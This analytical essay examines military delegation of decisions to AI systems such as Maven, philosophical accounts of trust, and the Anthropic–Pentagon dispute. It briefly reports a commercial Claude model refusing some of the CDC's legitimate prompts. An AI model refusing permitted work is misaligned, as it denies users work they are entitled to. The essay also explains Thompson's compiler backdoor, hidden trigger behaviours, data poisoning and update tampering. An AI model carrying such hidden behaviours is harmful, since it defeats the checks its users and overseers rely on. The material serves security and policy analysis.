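# Trust and hacking when military and strategic decisions are delegated to machines

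## The decisions handed to machines and the people behind them

Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it make the decision or letting it choose most of what a person sees before deciding. Armed forces do both. A few weapons choose their own targets once a soldier has switched them on. Far more often, software sifts satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted messages and gives a short list to an officer, who then decides. These decisions are war-relevant, meaning they bear on starting, fighting, escalating or ending a war. Some are also information-sensitive, meaning they depend on facts that a state must keep secret, so a machine can do damage by revealing too much even when its answer is right.

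Anyone who delegates a decision to a machine relies on it, meaning that they act on an expectation about how it will behave. Trust is a harder notion that also involves someone's good will or commitments. In war, a rival state gains when a weapon misses or a warning system fails to sound, and it may be able to cause such failures.

### Four kinds of delegation

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US definition, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is nearly the same and includes weapons that an operator can watch and override. Israel's Harpy drone is a standard example. It circles over an area until it detects a hostile radar signal, then dives on the source without anyone choosing that particular radar.

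Ukraine has drones that can finish an attack without their operator, though a person still picks the target. Эксперт's *Как искусственный интеллект меняет правила ведения войны*, a Russian magazine article on how AI changes the rules of war, relays a Reuters account from about November 2025 of drones that track a chosen target by its image in the onboard camera and keep flying at it after they lose contact with the operator. The Department of Defense set a similar limit in the version of its directive that preceded the 2023 update. Under that version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft that loses contact must not pick targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

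A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions for a person who formally makes the decision. The best-known example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a 2017 project to label drone imagery. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, says Maven identifies objects in images and video and alerts analysts to unusual activity almost as it happens. Palantir, the data-analysis company that develops Maven, has shown more of its features in public demonstrations. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and proposes a weapon for each target.

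The third kind is automated warning and response, and the argument for it is speed. The older US directive let supervised autonomous weapons intercept sudden or massed attacks on manned bases and craft, but never select people as targets. Эксперт reports that the British navy tested two programs at an exercise in 2021, Startle to help monitor the airspace and Sycoiea to help assess threats and choose countermeasures. The nuclear equivalent would be software that classifies radar and satellite readings as a missile launch, with minutes left to respond. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) consider what they call automated self-defence, where a machine's reply to a cyber attack, or a clash between uncrewed submarines, could start a war that no government had decided to start.

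A machine can also handle secrets between states. Suppose two rivals agree to scrap some warheads. The inspectors want proof that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the owner cannot let them measure it freely because the measurements would reveal the design. Arms-control researchers have proposed an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurement and shows only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Both states then depend on the same device, but the owner worries that it leaks and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show "yes".

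### How widely militaries use such systems

The growth is in decision support. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The war with Iran came between those dates, and Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said at the same conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, in October.

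Maven is one of many uses of AI at the Pentagon, which had counted 378 across the department by February 2026, according to GAO. General-purpose chatbots have spread even faster. More than 1.3 million people used the department's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to the department's own figure, cited in TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*.

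Less information is available on other countries. NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* lists Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting advanced decision-support systems, but gives no numbers.

These figures count users, projects and strikes, but not how many of the machine's suggestions were correct. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which instead rose. That is a reason to doubt the official enthusiasm, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the number of strikes its algorithms aided is still classified.

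### Degrees of delegation

A military can automate some steps of an attack and leave the rest to people. CNAS (2021), a Washington defence think tank, lists the functions as acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, bringing them to an operator's attention, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition. Discussions often reduce this division to whether a human is "in the loop", meaning nothing happens until a person acts, or "on the loop", meaning the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates the two arrangements with the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, respectively, and complains that people use the many competing terms interchangeably.

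By these definitions, Maven is not an autonomous weapon. Puscas (2022) writes in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that a system that uses machine learning to find a target and then presents it to a person, who decides whether to attack, is "not autonomous per se", although some of its functions are. Palantir likewise says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

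This classification is reasonable, but it reveals little about how much the person contributes, as a strike in Syria in October 2019 shows. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and had most of their surveillance trained on it. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were friends driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi's account of Maven's role comes from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If Manson's account is right, a person decided to fire, but the decision would not have arisen without the software.

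The targets a machine leaves out matter as much as those it recommends, because nobody deliberates over a target that never appears on the screen. The head of the US agency that then oversaw Maven said in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The 13,000 targets struck in 38 days come to about 14 an hour. The comparison is loose, since the first number is a claimed capacity and the second a wartime average. But if the system ever ran near that capacity, commanders would strike only a small fraction of the targets it proposed, and their ranking on the list would largely determine which ones. Fewer people would also be there to notice a strange entry, since one US Army corps reportedly used roughly 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war.

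Still, the human who gives final approval can be a valuable safeguard. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026 because an intelligence report placed nuclear weapons components on board. An analyst had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard report, and aircraft were already in the air when officials called the operation off. The military has not confirmed any of this. If it happened as described, officials prevented the boarding because they went back to the underlying material in time. That is hard to ensure,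 because the person who approves needs both time and evidence that did not come through the machine.

### What a trained model is

Most of these systems contain trained models. In older software, a programmer writes the rules, and anyone with access to the program can read and dispute them. An air-defence program, for example, might sound an alarm if an object flies above a certain speed and is losing height. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for recognising a military truck seen from above and half under a tree, so developers train a model to do it instead.

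Developers collect example pictures and have people label what is in each one. The model is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are close to random at the start. A computer runs a picture through the formula, compares the answer with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Developers trained Maven's vision models on millions of labelled images. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights and apply the formula to pictures it has never processed.

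The system usually produces a score rather than a yes-or-no answer, and somebody has to choose the score at which it marks an object with a yellow box. A lower cut-off means that the system misses fewer trucks but flags more farm vehicles. Whoever sets the cut-off is judging which mistakes are tolerable, though the officer looking at the box may never learn that anyone made that choice.

Chatbots are trained the same way on text, learning to predict what comes next in a sequence. Erskine and Miller conclude that a chatbot that produces a falsehood has not malfunctioned, since it did what its designers built it to do. This is a useful warning, because a chatbot writes a false statement about a ship's cargo as fluently as a true one. Erskine and Miller also claim that such models always make things up and sometimes happen to match reality, which goes too far for systems that developers also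 train for accuracy and connect to documents.

Engineers usually correct a model's behaviour by adding examples, retraining it and running new tests, because the behaviour is stored in the weights and not in a line of code they could fix. What the model learns also depends on where the examples came from. According to Shabibi, contractors first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Only testing in another country can show whether what they learned from Somali roads holds true there.

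### The people behind the system

Designers are all the people who shape what a system does before anyone uses it, and a system like Maven has many. Some gather or label the footage, and several contractors build the vision models. Reuters reported in March 2026 that Maven also used a language model, Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, with which the Pentagon was by then in open dispute. Palantir, the integrator, joins the models to the data feeds and decides what the user sees, while the government owns the platform. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) names OpenAI, xAI and Google as suppliers of models to the chatbot portal. All of this depends on chips and data centres, which the military mostly does not make. Mazol named computing power as one of the department's biggest challenges, because the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

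Operators are the people who configure, supervise or act on the system in use. For example, a commander decides where and why to deploy it, and an analyst reads the screen and passes information on. The roles of operator and designer can overlap. Stanley described fighting units that rebuild the process they receive to improve it. Such a unit partly designs what the next unit inherits.

No one in this chain sees all of it. The people who labelled trucks in drone footage did not know which strikes would depend on their labels, and the officer who approves a strike cannot tell from the screen how carefully the labellers worked.

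### Accident, misuse and manipulation

A delegated decision can go wrong by accident, without anyone intending harm. According to CNN's sources, this happened in the case of the Chinese ship, when an analyst asked a question in good faith and passed on a bad answer. A decision can also go wrong through misuse by the system's owner, when the system does what its operators want but what they want is wrong. For example, a commander who widened a target profile to include every adult man in a district would be misusing a system that worked correctly.

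Whether a use counts as misuse depends on whose rules apply. GAO notes that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon may therefore consider a use proper even if it breaks the supplier's terms.

A rival can manipulate a system by feeding it false signals or doctored scenes while it works as designed, or by altering the system itself through its data, code or hardware. FAS's *Weapons autonomy* records that the first US directive on autonomous weapons, from 2012, listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, along with human error, malfunctions and coding mistakes.

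If a model misjudges one picture in a thousand during trials, that rate is a fair guide to how often it will err by accident in the field, provided the pictures there resemble those in the trials. But it is a poor guide to manipulation, because an opponent who finds the one bad picture can show it to the system repeatedly, when he chooses.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that as AI-enabled military systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes hard to tell apart from ordinary failure. The chatbot in the ship affair had combined secret signals intelligence with open sources, which anyone can add to. If a third country had planted the error there, the officers preparing to board would have read the same report in the same standard format. A government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate against a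 state that did nothing. If it fails to recognize a real attack, it will retrain its model and leave the intruder in place.

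## What it means to trust a machine, and whether trust passes to its makers

An officer who approves a strike from Maven's list relies on the software. It is less clear whether he also trusts it or the people who made it. That depends on what trust is, and on how much of a machine's behaviour its makers can be held responsible for.

### Reliance and trust

Many philosophers now accept a distinction between relying on people and trusting them that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Relying on people means counting on how they will behave, whatever their reasons, while trusting them means counting on their good will. Baier imagines a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may rely on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off, or on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits, but they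 trust the shopkeeper only if they also expect him to want his customers unharmed.

Trust differs from reliance because someone who trusts can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours relied on him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Baier's first definition of trust is therefore "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will.

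Baier also treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. B usually has limited discretion over how to look after C, and can break the trust by exceeding it, even with the best intentions. Her example is a babysitter who decides the nursery would look better in purple and paints it.

On this account, nobody trusts a chair, although anyone who sits on one is vulnerable to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports that many philosophers agree. The same is true of a missile's guidance unit. But good will is a lot to expect from a contractor who will never meet the soldier, so it makes sense to count commitments as a basis for trust too. An engineer who signs a test report has made a commitment, and a soldier injured because the report was false has reason to feel betrayed.

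Some writers on military AI use "trust" more loosely. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, deliberately leaves out motive and accepts that positive expectations of a system's behaviour may be enough for trust. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman into how ordinary people use words related to trust. They found two groups of words, one for performance trust (reliable, capable) and one for moral trust (sincere, ethical), and people mostly look for the first set of qualities in machines. Performance trust in a machine is what Baier would call reliance. The stricter vocabulary is worth keeping because it affects what people do after a failure. An army replaces a part that wore out, but if somebody concealed that the part would wear out, the army also needs to find out who knew.

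### When prediction is not enough

Roff and Danks (2018) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the reliance soldiers place in ordinary equipment will not be enough for a truly autonomous weapon. A soldier needs his rifle to be predictable in conditions he knows, and if it jams, the reason is purely mechanical. They call this kind of reliance "thin trust" in the slides for a talk on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*.

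Soldiers need a fuller kind of trust in one another. Battlefields change quickly and training cannot cover every situation, so soldiers must be able to expect their comrades to act sensibly in circumstances nobody rehearsed. They can do so because they have an idea of their comrades' beliefs, values and usual behaviour.

Roff and Danks argue that an autonomous weapon will get neither thin nor thick trust. They mean a weapon that can respond to changes in its surroundings and make plans that go beyond its immediate goal, which they thought would probably exist in the near future. Such a machine can do new things even in a familiar setting, which rules out thin trust. Thick trust would require soldiers to understand the machine's values and dispositions. But the machine does not have human beliefs or desires, and soldiers don't learn what it has instead from the way armies now buy weapons and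 train them. Paradoxically, then, more autonomy leads to less trust.

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks describes a soldier who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile. For Danks, predictability depends on what the person deploying the system knows. The same robot may therefore be fairly predictable to the engineer who tested it but not to the soldier who switches it on, in which case teaching the soldier would close part of the gap.

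The most doubtful step is the claim that an autonomous weapon cannot be predictable enough, because what counts as enough depends on what a commander needs to predict. A commander can know that a Harpy will stay over a certain area and attack only radars without knowing its flight path. Wood points out that the laws of war already require combatants to be able to control a weapon's effects, so using an egregiously unpredictable weapon would be illegal. In an earlier article, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he objects that critics treat reliability as one simple measure.

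If nobody can predict a weapon's behavior within useful limits, it should not be in the field, however well soldiers understand its dispositions. If it does stay within limits, thin trust is mostly enough. Roff and Danks are most persuasive about the cases in between, where a weapon keeps to its area and its type of target but chooses badly among the targets there, for example by attacking a radar next to a hospital.

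Thick trust is also not quite trust in Baier's sense, which depends on good will. A general may understand an enemy's beliefs and values well enough to predict what he will do in a situation new to both of them, but the general does not trust him. Knowing a machine's dispositions would likewise help soldiers predict what it will do and give them better grounds for relying on it, but it would not give the machine good will.

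The paradox is best understood as a claim about how much trust soldiers can justify, since their actual attitudes may be the opposite. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams* that people already tend to trust highly complex systems too much.

### Handlers in place of users

Roff and Danks suggest several ways to build the missing trust. An army could give each machine a specialised handler, as it does with animals, or train the machine together with its whole unit in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. It could also change how it develops and buys weapons so that everyone involved understands them. They think an army may need to do all of these.

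Wood develops the idea of the handler into a full proposal, "humans-as-handlers". He starts from the fact that nobody can follow how a large trained model reaches its output. The usual remedy is explainable AI, software that gives reasons for its results. Wood doubts this is enough, because an explanation helps only someone who already trusts the system that produced it, and a wrong explanation can do more damage than none. He adds that people trust one another even though they are opaque to one another too.

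Wood bases trust on familiarity instead of transparency. A handler who has worked with a system for a long time can sense when it is likely to misbehave, as tank commanders can with their vehicles. Wood observes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

The handler would join while developers are still training the model. He would learn what data they use, watch the model make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field he would decide whether to "take off the leash", be able to halt a strike, and be responsible for the outcome. Afterwards he would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining. Wood wants handlers to regard the system as a teammate, even though he does not think it is an agent.

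The training is the best part of this proposal. Someone who has spent weeks making a system fail knows more about its limits than an officer who received it finished, so the training would address part of Roff and Danks's complaint about how armies buy weapons. But Wood offers only an untested sketch, and the comparison with pet owners supports it less than it seems to. He concedes in a footnote that familiarity may not translate directly into prediction, and that owners who know their animals well are not always better at predicting what they will do. An owner may therefore come to trust his dog more without predicting its behavior any better.

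Wood acknowledges that the comparison with dogs has limits. A single AI may run on many networked weapons, so one error can spread to all of them. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas an AI may fail because of bad data, poisoned data or electronic warfare, so the handler has to watch for different signs. Soldiers' attachment to machines is another problem. Wood cites a 2009 news report about a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, although armies buy such robots so that soldiers do not have to take such risks.

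Unlike a dog, a model can change overnight when its developer installs a new version, leaving the handler with instincts formed on the old one. British defence rules require continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their life, according to *Principles into Practice*, and a handler would have to get to know the system again just as often. Familiarity also does little to protect against an intruder who has hidden a behaviour that appears only on a chosen signal, because the handler has nothing unusual to notice until that signal comes.

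It is also not obvious that the handler should carry the responsibility. The policy group ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) describes brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack as design problems rather than operator problems, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It is fair to hold a handler responsible for releasing a weapon he had reason to doubt, but much harder to blame him for a flaw he could not have found.

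### The transfer argument

If a machine cannot betray a soldier, perhaps the people who made it can. The argument that trust passes to them runs as follows:

1. A machine has no commitments of its own.
2. Its behaviour depends on what people built, supplied and configured.
3. The person who uses it cannot check all of this.
4. Therefore, whoever relies on the machine must trust those people.

Balis and O'Neill come close to this view when they write that, in more mature uses of AI, the trusted party is most likely both the system and its provider.

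Premise 1 is fairly safe. A chatbot can produce a promise, and its training may lead it to act accordingly, but nobody can hold it to its word as a court or a colleague can hold a person. Wood is more willing than most to speak of trust in machines, but says it is unclear how an AI could be sincere at all. If a future system did have commitments, its users would have one more party to trust, but they would still depend on the people who built it.

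Premise 2 is true but incomplete. Developers choose the examples and the training method, but the resulting weights can produce behaviour that no one on the team wanted or foresaw. An honest, careful developer can therefore deliver a model that fails badly, so trusting the developer is not enough to make the model safe to rely on. An enemy can also influence what the machine does. Danks mentions that tape on a stop sign can make the vision systems of many self-driving cars mistake it for a speed limit sign, an error that no designer or supplier chose.

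Baier would ask what exactly the soldier trusts the makers with. He can reasonably trust them to search hard for failures and report what they find, even when it is embarrassing, but not to ensure that the machine behaves well in every situation, because they can't promise that. ARI wants Congress to make this a condition of sale. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to file a standard "model card" that lists the tests it ran, representative training data, known ways the system fails, and suitable uses. A supplier that left out a known failure would then break a specific commitment. Like Baier's babysitter, a supplier that changes a model without asking, after a unit has learned how it behaves, has exceeded what the unit entrusted to it, even if the new version scores better on tests.

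It is less clear who "those people" are. Baier suggests that trust is proper only if the trusted person has had some opportunity to accept or reject it. The workers who labelled Maven's drone footage did not know about the strikes to come, so they had no such opportunity. A soldier relies on their care, but it would be odd to say they betrayed him if they were careless. The contractor who hired them and the office that bought the system did accept responsibility. It therefore makes more sense to say that trust passes mainly to institutions. Balis and O'Neill consider the organisation around a system the hardest and arguably the most critical part of trust in military AI.

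### What inspection leaves open

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) gives the classic reason to doubt that premise 3 is a practical problem that more inspectors could solve. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the lecture on receiving the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into the binary, the string of numbers that the computer runs. Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a secret, always-valid password whenever it translates the program that checks passwords at login. Someone could read every line of the login program's source code and find nothing wrong.

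A suspicious reader could find the rule in the compiler's source code, so Thompson added a second rule. The compiler is itself a program, translated by an earlier copy of the compiler. Under the second rule, it recognises its own source code and inserts both rules into the new copy. After producing one altered binary this way, Thompson could delete both rules from the source. Anyone who then built a new compiler from the clean source would use the altered binary to do it, and so would get another altered binary. The login program would still accept the secret password, with no trace of it in any source code.

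Thompson concluded that nobody can trust code that they did not totally create themselves. He added that such tricks become harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-hidden one in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to find. In the lecture's abstract, he suggests that it may be more important to "trust the people who wrote the software". His own example shows that this is not enough. The people who wrote the login program were honest, but a user would also have to trust whoever made the compiler, and whoever made the tools that built it.

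Thompson was writing about ordinary programs, but the problem is worse with trained models. A login program has source code that is supposed to specify what it does, while a trained model has only its weights. Reading the training code does not reveal what the model learned from the data.

Thompson's conclusion is still too gloomy. In a note on an annotated copy of *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a reader describes a countermeasure from his own doctoral dissertation. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler from an unrelated maker, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect binary. Under the right conditions the two should be identical, and any difference is a warning. Instead of trusting the first compiler's makers, the inspector only has to assume that two unrelated groups did not plant the same trick, which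 is much easier to believe.

This kind of verification reduces the number of people a user must trust, but never to zero, because someone has to do the checks and make the equipment. Testing a trained model is harder than comparing two binaries and leaves the user with more to take on trust.

The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Just as Baier's customers could still rely on the guards after they stopped trusting the shop, an army that cannot check a supplier's work may rely on the supplier's fear of lawsuits or of losing the next contract. Balis and O'Neill cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who similarly argues that people need not trust an AI because they can engineer it for accountability and hold humans to account when it fails. Governments seem to prefer this approach. In *Reconciling Trust and Control*, McFarland finds that international discussions about regulating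 autonomous weapons focus on human control and hardly mention trust.

Whoever relies on a machine also relies on its makers, but has to trust them only where checks and penalties are inadequate. In war, they can soon become inadequate. A supplier's liability does little to help a state that has lost a battle because of a faulty model, and a court cannot easily punish a foreign intelligence service that tampered with a chip.

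### An illustration with four conditions

Suppose that a system is safe from betrayal only if four things are true: its designer is honest, nobody has tampered with its supply chain, its operator is competent, and no intruder has got in since delivery. Suppose also that each is 98% likely and that they are independent, meaning that learning about one tells us nothing about the others. These numbers are invented. The chance that all four hold is

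0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.92.

Four reassuring figures therefore leave about an 8% chance, or one in 13, that at least one condition fails.

The conditions are probably not independent, because they share causes. A dishonest designer can leave a way in for an intruder. An army in a hurry may skimp on both vetting suppliers and training operators. A competent operator is also more likely to notice an intrusion.

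For a single system, it hardly matters whether the four conditions are independent. Each fails 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 8%. If the same rare events caused all four to fail together, that chance would be only 2%. The chance that all four hold is therefore between 92% and 98%, and assuming independence puts it near the bottom of that range.

Dependence between systems is far more dangerous. Suppose an army keeps a second system in reserve, with the same 92% chance of being sound. If the two fail independently, both are compromised about 0.6% of the time. If they run the same model from the same supplier, a single act of sabotage can defeat both, and the chance that both are compromised could be almost 8%, about 13 times as high. The same is true of Wood's networked weapons. An army with a thousand drones that fail independently should expect to lose about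 78 and can carry on with the rest, but it may lose them all on the same day if they share a hidden flaw.

The 98% is suspect because a rival will target whichever condition is weakest, so a peacetime figure may not last. The 92% also doesn't measure how likely the machine is to make good decisions, because a model with an honest designer, a clean supply chain and a competent operator can still misjudge a situation.

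### What is new since the rifle

Soldiers have always depended on manufacturers. A rifle has no commitments, people made it, and the soldier who carries it cannot examine the steel. The transfer argument therefore applies to rifles too, so it may not show anything new about AI.

Thompson's argument already applies to a modern radio as much as to a drone, because the radio contains chips and compiled software. But a soldier can test a rifle by firing it on a range, because the range is similar enough to the field for the result to show how the rifle will work there. A trained model may do well on the range but fail in a different landscape.

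More importantly, the people who train a target-recognition model and set its cut-off partly decide who will be hit before any soldier is involved, whereas a rifle's maker does not. In Baier's terms, the army has given them discretion over that decision, while the rifle-maker only has to supply a sound tool. This applies equally to decision-support systems like Maven and to autonomous weapons.

Balis and O'Neill describe a wider disagreement about whether AI is a break with earlier technology. Some see it as another step in automation, and expect steady use in limited roles to make soldiers familiar with it and more confident in it. Others reply that no earlier technology was so useful to civilians, so easy to spread and so destructive at once, and that industry now leads development where governments once did. The role of industry matters most for trust, because a company that sells mainly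 to civilians has its own aims and rules, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has shown. Danks wants designers to ensure that such systems support the intentions and values of their users, rather than those of the company that produces them or a third party.

### Trustworthy for what purpose

Some critics think that discussing trust distracts from the more basic question of whom militaries will use AI against, and why. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024), a study of American, British and Australian defence documents, argues that militaries talk about making AI trustworthy and ethical instead of addressing that question. A US Navy strategy lists "ethics and trust" under the heading "how we will succeed". A Pentagon strategy describes trust as valuable because it enables rapid adoption, and a British one aims to keep ethical issues and questions of trust from impeding the development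 of AI. These documents present distrust as an obstacle to overcome, and seldom as a conclusion that someone might reach for good reasons.

The quotations support that criticism well. They are weaker evidence that talk of trust has displaced a political debate, because one would not expect a government to use a strategy for buying robots to explain which wars it intends to fight.

Still, the critics are right that trust between soldiers and suppliers does not make a war just. Baier warns at the start of her article that exploitation and conspiracy also thrive on trust. Wood makes a related point about purpose. A highly lethal drone may seem deeply untrustworthy to a peacekeeping force, even though a regular army considers the same drone trustworthy.

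The people such a system might target have no say in any of this. If Maven did pick out the vehicle in Syria in 2019, Barakat, who lost an arm in the strike, depended on the software's designers at least as much as the ground commander did. But his dependence was not trust in Baier's sense, which is accepted vulnerability, because nobody had asked him to accept it.

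## How much a supplier controls after the sale

How much a state should worry about a supplier depends partly on what the supplier can still control after the sale. A company that delivers a finished model and keeps no connection to it can do little afterwards, but a company that runs the satellites a drone needs can affect every flight.

### Four powers a supplier may keep

Built-in limits are things a system will not do because of how its designers made it. For example, a chatbot's training may lead it to refuse certain requests, and a drone's software may keep it out of certain airspace. Such a limit can halt an operation midway, but the supplier has to choose it in advance, usually without knowing which operation it will affect.

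Updates let a supplier change the system after the sale. A supplier that can install them over a network can alter the system during a battle. If the army tests and installs each update itself, an unwelcome change takes effect only if the tests miss it, and not until the next installation. A supplier can also withhold updates, which makes the system gradually less effective as the enemy brings in equipment that the old software cannot recognise.

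Some systems need a continuing service or fresh data, such as a satellite link, rented computing power or current maps. A supplier that provides these has the most direct power over an operation in progress, because it can cut them off whenever it chooses.

Contract terms are promises about how the customer will use the product, and the machine works the same if the customer breaks them. The supplier can sue or refuse to renew the contract, but either takes far longer than a battle. A contract term matters during an operation only if the customer obeys it, for instance by telephoning the supplier for permission.

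### The dispute over two restrictions

All four powers came up in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had special versions called Claude Gov. The usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While those restrictions were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

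In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's chatbot portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

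The Pentagon held that the law and the government should decide what the military may do, and that a company should not add its own rules. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noticed that these threats conflict, because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

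Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government's lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute.

Hegseth also accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal". Anthropic had never promised unrestricted use, and both restrictions had been in the policy from the start, so it is hard to see what commitment it broke. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, made more specific complaints. He said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, though nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use. Michael also said that the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception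 to a restriction. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a telephone call in the middle of an operation.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Michael set out the government's fear in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" in the hands of a hostile party.

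Anthropic denied in an appeals court filing that it had any "kill switch" or could see how the Pentagon uses a model after deployment, Axios' *Anthropic* reports. According to evidence in the California case, a deployed Claude model is static, so its weights stay the same until someone replaces the whole model. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there.

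The government soon changed its argument. At a hearing on 24 March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter a deployed model, according to S&P Global. He conceded that the government had no evidence that the company could update Claude without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way. He now argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future update. By the summer, the government was calling the threat "model poisoning".

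This fear is more plausible than the original one. A replacement model is an entirely new set of weights, so replacing the model would give a supplier its best chance to hide something. But Lin found nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to catch such a change. She also observed that many other vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update.

In one case, built-in limits also got in the way of government work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice. Still, a refusal is a problem for the customer whatever the reason, and in a war the fix may come too late.

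### Two laws and two rulings

On 3 March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but they define the risk differently.

The risk under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 is that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The risk under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 is that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it, as a National Law Review analysis for contractors explains. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation in California and the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

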